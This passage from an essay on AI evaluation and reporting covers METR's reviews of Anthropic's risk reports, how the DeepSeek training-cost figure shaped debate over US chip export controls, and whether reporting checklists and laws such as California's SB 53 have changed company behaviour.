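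METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research follow the same pattern. In the spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's conclusion about the February models but didn't think the report adequately supported it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August chapter, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". That is compatible with Anthropic's public statement that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, since its private estimate of the speedup was just under 2. Whether the news sounds reassuring depends largely on which statement a reader sees first.

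For its October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR had far more access for the work published in November, but Anthropic redacted heavily. METR could say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions, though outsiders still have to trust its judgement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that talk of outside "auditing" is premature. Auditors use settled methods to check standard claims, and companies don't yet make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI. She proposes publishing more of the evidence so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. Publication would also make it harder for a company to settle the question by choosing its own wording, though it would give competitors some of the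 information that Anthropic redacted.

### DeepSeek and the argument over chip exports

The US has also changed what it measures in its controls on chip exports to China. In October 2022 it restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then made the H800, which was as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia next designed the H20, which has much less processing speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is better suited to running trained models than to training them.

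DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and when its $5.6 million figure made headlines in January 2025, both sides of the debate over export controls cited it. Opponents argued that a Chinese company had matched American models on second-rate chips for very little money, so the controls were futile and only cost American firms sales. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had used chips that later rules would have blocked, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip embargo, not money, as the company's main problem. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that month that cheaper training leads companies to train bigger models instead of spending less, so access to chips would matter more.

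The figure couldn't settle the dispute because it was the cost of one training run at rental rates, whereas export controls limit how many chips a country can accumulate. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers was more relevant. It weakened the claim that chips hardly mattered and also showed that the controls hadn't prevented a Chinese company from building a large stock of chips.

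In April 2025 the American government began to require licences for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China because of the chip's bandwidth. That month a House of Representatives committee published a report on DeepSeek that called for tighter controls. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences after all. The $5.6 million figure was the same throughout, so it's hard to attribute either decision to it. Its clearest effect was to shift the debate from how many chips DeepSeek had, which was more relevant, to how cheap the model was. Because the American controls counted bandwidth, they also restricted the computing that models use at run time, which the EU's threshold doesn't count.

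### Which remedies have changed behaviour

Defining a milestone in advance works best when an outside body writes the definition. Livermore had to report that its August 2021 shot fell short of ignition because the US academies had defined the term in 1997. Anthropic had also defined its research threshold in advance, but it revised the definition a month before the August report.

Publishing both scores has helped in at least one case, when ARC Prize's figures allowed Fortune and TNW to correct their stories about GPT-6 Astra. Stating costs and attempts is less common. ARC Prize lists what each run cost, but *Evaluation Cards* found that developers often leave out even basic test settings.

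Several groups have tried to improve AI testing and reporting with checklists. STREAM (ChemBio), from 2025, drew on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. Bean and colleagues ended their review with a checklist for people designing new benchmarks, and NIST's January 2026 draft lists practices for running and reporting tests. There is little sign yet that these documents have changed how companies report.

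Older checklists offer some evidence that reporting standards can work. Medical journals adopted the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials in the 1990s. A Cochrane review led by Lucy Turner (2012) pooled 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials, and found that journals endorsing CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting. Only five of the differences were statistically significant, and better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT. In machine learning, the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, along with a policy encouraging authors to share their code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters in a year, though the policy may have contributed more than the checklist. Journal editors and conference organisers could reject papers, but nobody has that power over a company's launch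 post.

Outside review has led to changes in company reports. Anthropic sent METR a revised sabotage report in March, after METR reviewed the February text, and METR expected similar changes to the February risk report after its review in May. Revising a report is a much smaller step than changing a decision about a model, and neither review stopped a release.

Governments have started to turn company frameworks into legal duties, as Williams and Freund also describe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days, but the developer still writes the thresholds. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for such laws. In the exchange with Amodei, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, argues that this framework is weaker than the main policy and does not cover models that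 the company uses only internally. If the legal duty applies to that framework, Anthropic could again rewrite the research threshold in its main policy without having to explain the change to the state.
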